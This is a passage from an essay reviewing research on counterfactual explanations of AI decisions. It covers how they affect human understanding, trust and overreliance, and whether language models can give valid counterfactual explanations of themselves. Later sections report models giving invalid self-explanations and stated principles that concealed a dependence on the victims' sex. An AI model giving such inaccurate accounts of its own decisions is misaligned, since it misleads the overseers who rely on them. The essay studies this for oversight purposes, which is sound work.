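They never asked what people thought the model had used, or how people expected it to judge the next employee. A note about correlation may not help people answer either question. A reader can accept that a higher income might not make anyone more likely to repay and still believe that the lender's rule gave income the most weight.

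A mistaken belief about the world could make a bad rule look reasonable to an overseer. Suppose a reviewer learns from an explanation that a hiring system would have accepted a rejected applicant if he had had an expensive haircut. She ought to find that alarming, but this evidence suggests that the explanation may instead make her more likely to think haircuts matter for the job.

### Predictions of the next decision

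Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested whether explanations help people predict a system's decisions. Participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and rated how helpful the explanation for each decision was. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, for example that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read matching causal explanations, for example that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. Participants then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

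Other participants did the same for an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The researchers created these cases by renaming the features in the alcohol cases, so that units of alcohol became pH and a full or empty stomach became a technical rating. The logic was identical, but people couldn't draw on what they knew about drinking.

In the first experiment, 177 participants found the counterfactuals more helpful than the causal statements but predicted the app's decisions no better with them, so how helpful people find an explanation is poor evidence of how well they understand the system. Participants were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. All the cases were close to the limit, which made them hard. Every participant saw explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how much explanations helped compared with having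 none. According to Byrne, other studies have found that counterfactuals do improve predictions compared with no explanation, but that causal explanations improve them just as much.

Another 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactuals than after causal statements when the app had judged it safe, but less often when the app had judged it unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that people benefit most from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. The lender's letter explains a bad outcome by describing a good one, the combination that led to less agreement with the app.

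In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so some drinkers were supposedly over the limit because they had drunk too little. People found these explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they could tell the alcohol ones were wrong. Yet after seeing the alcohol app get 16 cases wrong, they correctly predicted only 42% of its next decisions, because more often than not they still expected it to be right. For chemicals, they correctly predicted 52% of the decisions, which is close to guessing.

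People seem to have used their own knowledge of alcohol to predict what a sensible system would do. That works as long as the system is sensible, but an overseer has to anticipate the cases in which it isn't. Real systems are rarely wrong every time, though, and occasional errors might be easier or harder to learn from than constant ones.

### From volunteers to trained overseers

The participants in all these studies of AI explanations were members of the public, and the online sessions lasted about 15 minutes or less. An overseer works with one system for months, may learn how its decisions turned out, and has a professional reason to be careful. She might overcome some of these mistakes with practice, but none of the experiments lasted long enough to test this.

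Technical training does not guarantee that people will interpret explanations correctly. Xuan and colleagues cite one study that found data scientists widely misused explanation tools, and another in which practitioners' expectations of feature attributions did not consistently match the methods' assumptions. Neither finding is specifically about minimal changes. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students had some familiarity with bail decisions, but rules that left out race still misled them.

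Knowledge of the field and knowledge of the model probably protect against different mistakes. An experienced loan officer has firm views on why people fail to repay, so an explanation may do little to change her beliefs about the world. The lack of an effect for education and job sector is consistent with this. Also consistent with this, Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to sway people at least as much in fields they know less well. But the loan officer may know no more than the applicant about how the model weighs income against postcode. A data scientist who built the model would know that, but might not notice if it had learned something absurd about lending.

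Expertise in lending could make the system's mistakes harder to predict. The people who knew about alcohol could recognise a bad explanation, yet they were worse at predicting what the faulty app would do than the people who knew nothing about the chemicals. A loan officer may likewise spot a wrong refusal in front of her but struggle to predict which applicants the system will wrongly refuse next.

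## Experiments on understanding, trust and overreliance

A reviewer who misreads a letter about income can still catch the lender's mistakes if she checks every refusal herself. The misreading does harm when it makes her trust the system too much or makes her more likely to accept its recommendations. Researchers have tested both effects, but less often than the popularity of these explanations would suggest. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any test with users.

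### What the experiments measure

The most direct way to test whether people understand a system is to show them new cases and ask what it will decide. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) uses a variant in which people predict which case the model will be more confident about. Asking people how well they understand a system is easier, but their answers can be badly wrong. People tend to overestimate how well they understand the workings of common things, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

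Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. It adopts a definition in which reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

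High trust alone does not show overconfidence, because the system may be accurate enough to justify it. A reviewer who rates her trust in the lender's system at 80 out of 100 is probably too trusting if it is right 60% of the time, but not if it is right 99% of the time. An explanation might also raise her trust by helping her see that the system is good. To show that she is overconfident, an experimenter has to compare her trust with the system's record, or her confidence in her own answers with how many are right.

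Counting how often people follow advice has the same weakness. Suppose three reviewers each see 100 recommendations to accept or refuse an applicant, of which 80 are right.

| Reviewer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |

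B and C follow the system equally often, but B makes no mistakes and C makes 32. C follows four fifths of the right advice and four fifths of the wrong advice, so she isn't telling the two apart. A doesn't tell them apart either, but she makes fewer mistakes than C because the system is usually right. An explanation that turned C into A would both increase her overreliance and improve her decisions.

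Experiments also need a group that sees the system's output without an explanation. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether people followed wrong advice because of the explanation or would have followed it anyway.

### Slightly better predictions

Warren and colleagues tested 127 online volunteers with a drink-driving app much like the one Celar and Byrne used. The app based its decisions on units of alcohol, weight, gender, time spent drinking and whether the person had eaten. In 40 practice cases, participants guessed the app's decision and then saw the right answer. One group also read what would have changed the decision, such as drinking three units instead of four. Another group read a cause, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The rest read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted 40 new decisions without feedback or explanations.

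The trust and satisfaction scores in the table are sums of eight ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Trust | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Satisfaction | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |

For predictions, only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was significant, and it amounts to about 51 right answers out of 80 instead of 47. The cases also suited counterfactuals, because Warren and colleagues kept only those in which changing a single feature would flip the decision.

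Between the practice cases and the new ones, people got better at judging by gender and by whether someone had eaten, but not by units, weight or time, regardless of what they had read. Warren and colleagues suspect that people learn more easily from features with few possible values. Income, the feature in the lender's letter, has many possible values.

People trusted the app more and were more satisfied after counterfactuals than after causal statements, but neither score was significantly higher than with no explanation. Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals pose no greater risk of misplaced trust than plain descriptions. This goes further than their evidence, because the average trust score was about 0.44 standard deviations higher with counterfactuals than with no explanation, and an experiment with about 40 people per group would often miss a real difference of that size.

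The researchers also never tested whether people would follow wrong advice. The app applied a standard formula consistently, and participants only had to predict its output, so their trust might have been entirely reasonable.

### Following wrong advice

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested a system that made mistakes. Healthy volunteers imagined having type 1 diabetes and chose an insulin dose with a computer's advice. Some saw a contrastive rule with each piece of advice. In the paper's example, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Such a rule serves much the same purpose as a minimal-change explanation, but gives thresholds instead of one altered case. Other participants saw two similar past situations, one with the same advice and one with different advice, and the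 rest saw no explanation.

In the first of two experiments, each with 45 people, people who had seen the rules were much better at naming the factor that had decided the advice. They also rated their understanding higher than people without explanations did, but they were not significantly better at predicting the system's advice in new situations. Across all participants, self-rated understanding was almost uncorrelated with correct predictions (−0.007).

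Being able to name the decisive factor is a benefit, but the system had one to name because each of its rules concerned a single factor, such as a plan to drink more than one unit of alcohol. Our lender's rule adds up three features, so a reader who looks for a single decisive feature has misunderstood the rule.

In the second experiment, the advice was wrong a third of the time, and participants could learn this from feedback on 18 practice decisions. In the next 30 decisions, people who saw rules or examples took the advice more often than people who saw neither, but their decisions were not significantly better. They probably followed more of the wrong advice as well as more of the right advice, because following more of only the right advice should have improved their decisions.

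This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The result for rules was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person who rarely followed the advice. With about 15 people per group, they could also have missed a modest improvement in decisions.

Participants in both experiments estimated how often the system was right. The average estimate was 75.2% in the first experiment, where the system was always right but participants received no feedback, and 74.8% in the second, where it was right 66.7% of the time. Participants in the second experiment had seen the system make mistakes but still overestimated its accuracy by about eight percentage points.

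*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports the opposite effect in a clinical task. Seven therapists, averaging almost 13 years' experience, and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth. They scored each movement, saw an AI system's score with an explanation, and could then change their own. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three features that SHAP ranked highest. In the other, it also included text describing how features would have to change for the AI to give a different score.

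Each participant assessed eight movements in each condition, and the AI scored five of them wrongly. With the added counterfactuals, participants accepted 39 fewer wrong scores but rejected 10 more right ones, so they made 29 fewer mistakes in 136 decisions. The two groups differ considerably when these changes are expressed as shares of the wrong and right scores each group saw.

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
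|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong scores accepted | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| More right scores rejected | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The laypeople became better at telling right scores from wrong ones. The therapists became less willing to accept either kind, by about the same amount, which looks more like general suspicion than better judgement. With only seven therapists, this result could easily be due to chance.

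Being more suspicious of a system helps when it is wrong five times in eight, as it was in the chosen cases. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, adding counterfactuals would reduce laypeople's mistakes only if the system were wrong more than about 19% of the time, and therapists' mistakes only above about 48%. Lee and Chew's models did much better in ordinary testing than in the chosen cases, scoring 0.93 and 0.79 out of 1 on F1, a standard performance measure, for the two aspects of movement.

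Average trust was 73.78 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45.20 with counterfactuals added. Lee and Chew point out that the lower figure is closer to the 37.5% of scores that were right. But participants found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and spent 18 more seconds on each decision. Their trust may have fallen because they disliked the extra text, not because they noticed the AI's mistakes.

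Nobody in this experiment saw the AI's score without an explanation. The charts may have encouraged people to accept wrong scores, and the counterfactuals may only have partly offset this effect. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse after seeing its output than they had alone, even with counterfactuals.

The results are therefore compatible with those of van der Waa and colleagues. People may follow advice more often with a minimal-change explanation than with none, but less often than with a chart of important features.

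### Recent experiments with an unexplained system for comparison

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 online participants to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some worked without AI. Some saw an AI system's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy in earlier tests. Others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and SHAP attributions. The AI was right about five of the eight loans. In the tests planned in advance, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions.

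Their exploratory analyses were more favourable to counterfactuals but are hard to interpret. Cau and Spano write that counterfactuals made people agree more with correct predictions but also tended to lower people's accuracy when predictions were correct. With only two options, agreeing with a correct prediction is the same as deciding correctly, so the two claims can't both be true. The published estimates seem to fit a simpler account, in which counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions and made little difference when the AI was right. That would be good for overseers, but it needs an experiment designed to test it.

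Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions. The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. When confidence was high, the odds that people would agree with a prediction were about 3.4 times as high as when it was low.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance from people's behaviour instead of a questionnaire. People who saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give one altered value, did not rely on the AI significantly more than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a range of values did rely on it significantly more, but only if they could see all the features of the case. When the experimenters hid key features, every group, including the one that saw no explanation, followed the AI in most scenarios. A reviewer who has the lender's letters but not the applicants' files is in a similar position, and she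 may accept the decisions because she cannot check them.

*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023) tested medical professionals. According to King's College London, they confirmed or rejected prescriptions in a realistic mock-up of their usual software, which showed an AI recommendation and sometimes an explanation. Counterfactuals were one of four kinds of explanation. The paper concludes that explanations in general can lead to overreliance, so professional training did not remove the risk.

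### Arguing both sides

A language model can write a fluent explanation for an answer and for its opposite. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing both explanations makes people more careful. They recruited 80 online workers, 16 for each of five conditions, and gave each worker 20 claims to judge as true or false. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the explanations based on Wikipedia passages. When it explained only its own answer, that answer was right for about 78% of the claims.

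The table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether the model's one-sided explanation reached the right answer.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong one-sided explanation were less accurate than people who had no help. People who read both sides were much more accurate on the same claims, but 14 percentage points less accurate on claims where the one-sided explanation was right. At these rates, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time. Showing both sides also did not help significantly more than showing the Wikipedia passages, although the passages took people about two and a half times as long to read as a one-sided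 explanation.

The arguments for the wrong side could be convincing. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The model gave his rank as third when asked to support the claim and as fifth, which is correct, when asked to refute it. A reader with no other information had to choose between two confident statements.

Si and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. People who read explanations were less confident than those who read the Wikipedia passages, yet they did much worse when the model was wrong. A study that treated high confidence as the only sign of overreliance would have missed this. People may follow a system because they have nothing better to go on, even when they aren't very sure it is right.

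These two-sided explanations are not minimal-change explanations, because they don't show what would have changed the model's answer. But the results suggest that presenting an alternative outcome leads people to weigh the evidence instead of accepting the answer, which makes their decisions less accurate when the answer was right. One way to limit this loss of accuracy is to argue the other side only to people who seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) did this for users who rated their trust above 8 out of 10, and reports less overreliance and more accurate decisions in almost all settings.

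Fluent explanations may affect experts less. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained itself in plain language. Laypeople were more likely to trust the tool when its explanation was persuasive, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. According to Digital Health Insights, wrong answers reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one.

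### Finding a driver that should not be there

An overseer most needs an explanation when the system relies on something improper and nobody has told her. Experimenters can recreate this situation by building a model with a known flaw and checking whether people find it. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this with a bail model that used race and gender, but they explained it with rules summarising the whole model.

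In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted irrelevant cues in images. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray of a prepubescent child's hand, so that a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the model switched to the answer paired with that cue. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time.

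This check is itself a minimal change, since it alters one thing to see whether the output flips. It worked well because the researchers knew what to alter. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend models that identified dog breeds. Some saw only the models' predictions. Others also saw a heat map of the pixels that mattered, a score for the model's reliance on particular concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the models might rely on irrelevant cues.

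Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who knew about the possible cues, only those shown concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

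Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer and found that the heat maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the model did not use it. The heat maps could therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real flaws. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic case, arguing that some kinds of explanation may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to score explanations for this, but a human reader may still miss a difference that a score can detect.

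None of the three kinds of explanation in this experiment described a minimal change. Warren and colleagues cite a more relevant earlier study, in which some people learned how the input would have to change to alter the outcome. These people were better at spotting unfairness in individual cases than people who saw other kinds of explanation, but they also tended to judge the system as fairer.

For our lender, a letter that names the postcode could have the first effect, and a letter about income could have the second. A reviewer who already suspects that the postcode matters can ask the lender to change the postcode and rerun the case, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added the hospital tag.

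### Which claims about overconfidence survive

The experiments differ in what they compared and in whether people ever faced wrong advice.

| Experiment | People | What they compared | Was the system wrong? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 127 volunteers | Counterfactual, causal or no explanation | No | Slightly better predictions than with no explanation, with no significant rise in trust |
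| Van der Waa and colleagues, first experiment | 45 volunteers | Contrastive rules, examples or no explanation | No | Higher self-rated understanding with rules, but not significantly better predictions |
| Van der Waa and colleagues, second experiment | 45 volunteers | The same | In a third of cases | More advice followed with rules or examples, but no significantly better decisions |
| Lee and Chew | 7 therapists, 10 laypeople | Feature chart with or without counterfactuals | In 5 of 8 cases | Fewer wrong scores accepted and more right ones rejected with counterfactuals |
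| Cau and Spano | 288 volunteers | Four kinds of explanation, AI alone or no AI | In 3 of 8 cases | No significant difference in accuracy in planned tests |
| Si and colleagues | 80 online workers | One-sided or two-sided explanations, passages, both or neither | In 22% of cases | Less overreliance with both sides, but lower accuracy when the model was right |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people, about half with modelling experience | Three other kinds of explanation or none | Some models relied on a planted cue | No clear rejection of flawed models without a warning |

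These results do not support the claim that minimal-change explanations generally make people trust a system more than no explanation does. Warren and colleagues found no significant increase, and *Improving understanding and trust in AI* describes other studies' results as mixed. In Lee and Chew's experiment, trust was lower with counterfactuals than with a feature chart alone.

There is better evidence that people's sense of understanding is a poor guide to what they understand. Van der Waa and colleagues found almost no correlation between perceived and actual understanding. Celar and Byrne's findings on helpfulness and Xuan and colleagues' findings on confidence are consistent with this. An overseer's report that the letters help her understand the system is therefore weak evidence that they do.

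Whether these explanations increase overreliance is unsettled. The best evidence that they do comes from van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment, which was small and didn't count wrong advice separately. Cau and Spano's exploratory results suggest the opposite. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly and tried various ways of improving it, including explanations. They counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect. They did not combine the results into a single estimate, which would be difficult because researchers disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the review provides little evidence about professional overseers.

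For the lender's reviewer, the most dangerous overconfidence would be certainty that postcodes play no part. None of the experiments in the table measured this. Researchers could test for it by planting a postcode penalty in a lending model and showing its decisions to two groups of reviewers, one of which would also get letters that were true but mentioned only income. Both groups would then be asked whether the system uses postcodes and how sure they are. If the reviewers with letters were more confident that postcodes didn't matter, the letters would have misled them, even if their trust in the system had not risen.

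## Language models that write their own minimal-change explanations

The lender's letter may leave out the postcode, but its £38,000 figure is correct because someone ran the altered details through the lender's rule. Suppose the lender instead gives its applications to a language model, which decides each case by writing "approve" or "refuse". When a reviewer asks what would have turned a refusal into an approval, the model writes that answer too. Nobody searches for the change, and the model can answer without processing the altered application.

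The model's statement can therefore be false. It may write that an income of £34,000 would have been enough, yet still refuse the applicant at £34,000. If it writes £90,000, the statement may be true but of little use to her. Even an exact figure can mislead her in the same ways as the lender's letter.

### Checking the answer in a fresh conversation

To check such a statement, someone has to give the model the altered application in a new conversation and see whether the decision changes. In the old conversation, the model's earlier claim can influence the result, because a language model's output depends on all the text it is given.

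In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured this influence in seven openly available models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the internal settings counted to measure a model's size. Each model answered a question, revised the question so that its answer would change to one the researchers had chosen, and then answered the revised question. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed a starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26. The explanation is invalid because the model did not answer 25; the correct answer has no bearing on validity.

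The table shows how often three of the larger models' revised maths problems produced the intended answer.

| Model | New conversation | Earlier conversation left in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |

When the models could see the earlier conversation, they were probably repeating the number the researchers had asked for. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to confirm its explanation in the same chat is relying on this weaker check. The earlier conversation can also lower validity. On hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's validity from 90% to 77%.

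Five of the seven models produced valid changes for 84% to 90% of those decisions in a new conversation, while no model exceeded 13% on the maths problems. Making an applicant look more deserving is presumably easier than hitting an exact number. But a change can make an applicant look far more deserving than necessary, and nobody can try every possible rewording of free text to find out whether a smaller change would have been enough.

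### Overshooting and falling short

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using cases with only two to four features and collecting each model's decision on every possible combination of their values. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, given their age and education (1,920 combinations). They also judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600), and whether a patient had heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936). With every decision on record, the researchers could look up the nearest case that a model decided differently, whether or not its decisions were correct.

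The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Mayne and colleagues measured validity as the share of proposed changes that flipped the model's decision in a new conversation. For valid changes, they also measured excess distance, which is how much further the proposed case is from the original than the nearest case that would have flipped the decision. Distance is the average change across all features, with each change expressed as a share of that feature's range.

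Suppose adding 500 square feet to a house would have flipped the decision about it, but the model's explanation adds 5,000. Dividing each change by the 9,500-square-foot range of floor area, and then by the number of features, which is four, gives distances of about 0.01 and 0.13. The excess distance is 0.12, or 12% of the distance between the two most different houses in the data.

The researchers first asked each model to revise the details so that its decision would change. In a separate conversation, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they measured distance. The table gives averages across the seven models.

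| Data | Validity, any change | Excess distance, any change | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.14% | 0.13 | 36.30% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

When any change would do, o3's proposals were always valid, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost anything that can price houses would classify that house as expensive, so the proposal doesn't show at what point o3 starts to do so.

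When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the share of o3's proposals that were valid fell to between 32% and 50%. Those valid proposals were very close to the smallest possible change, but the models mostly succeeded on cases that started near the decision boundary. On average across all models and data sets, proposals exactly matched the smallest change in 2.89% of cases when any change would do and in 14.9% when the researchers asked for the smallest. No model achieved an exact match in more than 32% of cases on any data set.

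An applicant who acts on an explanation that overshoots wastes effort but gets her loan. If the explanation falls short, the lender refuses her again despite her effort. An explanation that falls short could also lead a reviewer to believe that £33,000 would have been enough, and so to file a clear refusal as a borderline case. The averages for excess distance leave out invalid changes, so they don't show how far short the failures fell.

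### Why the models miss

Unstable decision boundaries do not seem to explain most of the models' failures. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, and its decisions varied only in a narrow band near the boundary. Of the explanations that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings.

Poor arithmetic is another possible explanation. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives, and asked which alternative was closest to the house by the researchers' measure of distance. Across 1,000 trials, o3 was always right and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time. The other four scored between 58% and 72%, compared with 25% for guessing. Poor arithmetic may have held those four back, but it can't explain why o3 failed.

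The wording of the request also did not seem to matter. Mayne and colleagues tried 20 versions of each request on Llama 3.3 70B, and none produced changes that were both valid and small. The same trade-off appeared with three other measures of distance and with a setting that makes the models' output more random.

The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the models don't predict their own behaviour. They read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering in 30 examples about house prices. The model compared distances correctly, but it reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general and never explicitly tried to predict its own decision. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that required it to consider at least five candidates and predict its decision on each. Validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, while excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033,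 and many of the predictions were wrong.

Mayne and colleagues point out that training rewards a model for knowledge of the world and for good answers, but not for predicting what it would write in a separate conversation. They leave open whether better training could fix this. The evidence about reasoning comes from a single model, and what a model writes before answering may not match how it reaches the answer.

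### Whether larger models do better

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at this task, but *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a strong relationship with size. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to flip its own answer, and the researchers ran the edited text separately to check whether the answer changed. On average, validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

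The average hides a levelling-off among the largest models. These are the Qwen results with the simplest prompt.

| Parameters | Valid changes, film reviews | Valid changes, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| 14 billion | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| 32 billion | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters is about three doublings, which at 12 points each should add about 37 points. The Llama models gained less than 3 points on film reviews.

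This explains part of the disagreement. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, so they could not have seen the steep improvement among smaller models. They also compared models from different companies, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, which makes an effect of size easier to detect.

The tasks differ too. To flip its verdict on a film review, a model can replace words of criticism with words of praise, which takes a good command of English but little knowledge of where its own decision boundary lies. In one example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a film that was dull, predictable and unengaging becomes engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Replacing "dull" alone might have been enough. They measured how much of the original text survived, not whether a smaller edit would also have worked,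 so some of their valid changes may be larger than necessary, as o3's were when it made houses enormous. The two sets of results are compatible if larger models get better at flipping their verdicts but no better at finding the smallest change that does so.

Results from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues suggest that increasing model size helps some model families more than others. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced valid changes more often than the 8-billion-parameter one on all six data sets. Results for Gemma and Mistral were mixed. On pairs of sentences, for example, the smaller Gemma model's changes were valid 91% of the time, compared with 23% for the larger model.

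Kalyvas and colleagues also tried prompting the model to list the words responsible for its answer and then change only those. They scored the edits by how many fell within passages that human readers had marked as evidence. This prompt scored highest in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, but it often produced fewer valid changes than a prompt that kept the original answer in the conversation. Compared with the simplest prompt, it raised validity in 11 combinations and lowered it in 9.

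Validity fell on both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models, and in all six comparisons the edits matched human evidence better. With Qwen 32B on film reviews, the share of edits within the marked passages rose from 43% to 60%, while validity fell from 92% to 82%. A reviewer who judges explanations by whether they cite sensible evidence would have preferred the less accurate ones.

The newest models in the three studies, GPT-4.1 and o3, date from April 2025, and companies have released several generations since. Newer models may locate their boundaries better, but the seven models showed no clear link between this ability and general ability, which is a reason not to assume so. A model with the right tools could also test altered cases on a fresh copy of itself. Its explanation would then be based on a search again, and its figures would be as reliable as that search.

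### Predicting a model from its explanation

Researchers have tested newer models on the broader question of whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict its other decisions. In these experiments, the models explain their decisions with reasons in ordinary prose rather than minimal changes. The minimal change is in the test, where the reader has to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question.

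Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no judgements about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and explained each one. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed from the original in at most two features, with and without the explanation. Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which removed between 11% and 37% of their mistakes.

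Most of this benefit remained when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the original explanations removed 35.9% of the predictors' mistakes and the substitutes removed 31.7%. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in every family. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. If so, that knowledge accounts for only a small part of the explanations' usefulness.

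In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The first decision depended on the victims' sex, but a reader who relied on the stated principle would have expected the car to continue in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question. Each model answered each question only once, so some contradictions may be due to random variation.

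In the income data, explanations that changed race or sex were no more likely to mislead than those that left them the same. Explanations that changed education or occupation misled more often, which suggests that the models struggled to describe how they used complicated evidence and were not mainly concealing bias. This is mildly reassuring for a compliance officer, but an average can't rule out a hidden postcode penalty in a particular system.

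The readers in that experiment were language models, and people seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
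|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement was roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale. Some of that increase may come from practice, because the explanations appeared only in the second phase. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that a model's explanations of its own decisions can make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate.

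The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question, and did harm when they included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

When Hong and Roth used language models as the readers, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. The gains of 11% to 37% in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* may therefore overstate what a human overseer would gain. But GPT-4 is much older than the models tested in that paper, and nobody has run the same experiment with human readers and explanations from recent models.

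### Training models to predict themselves

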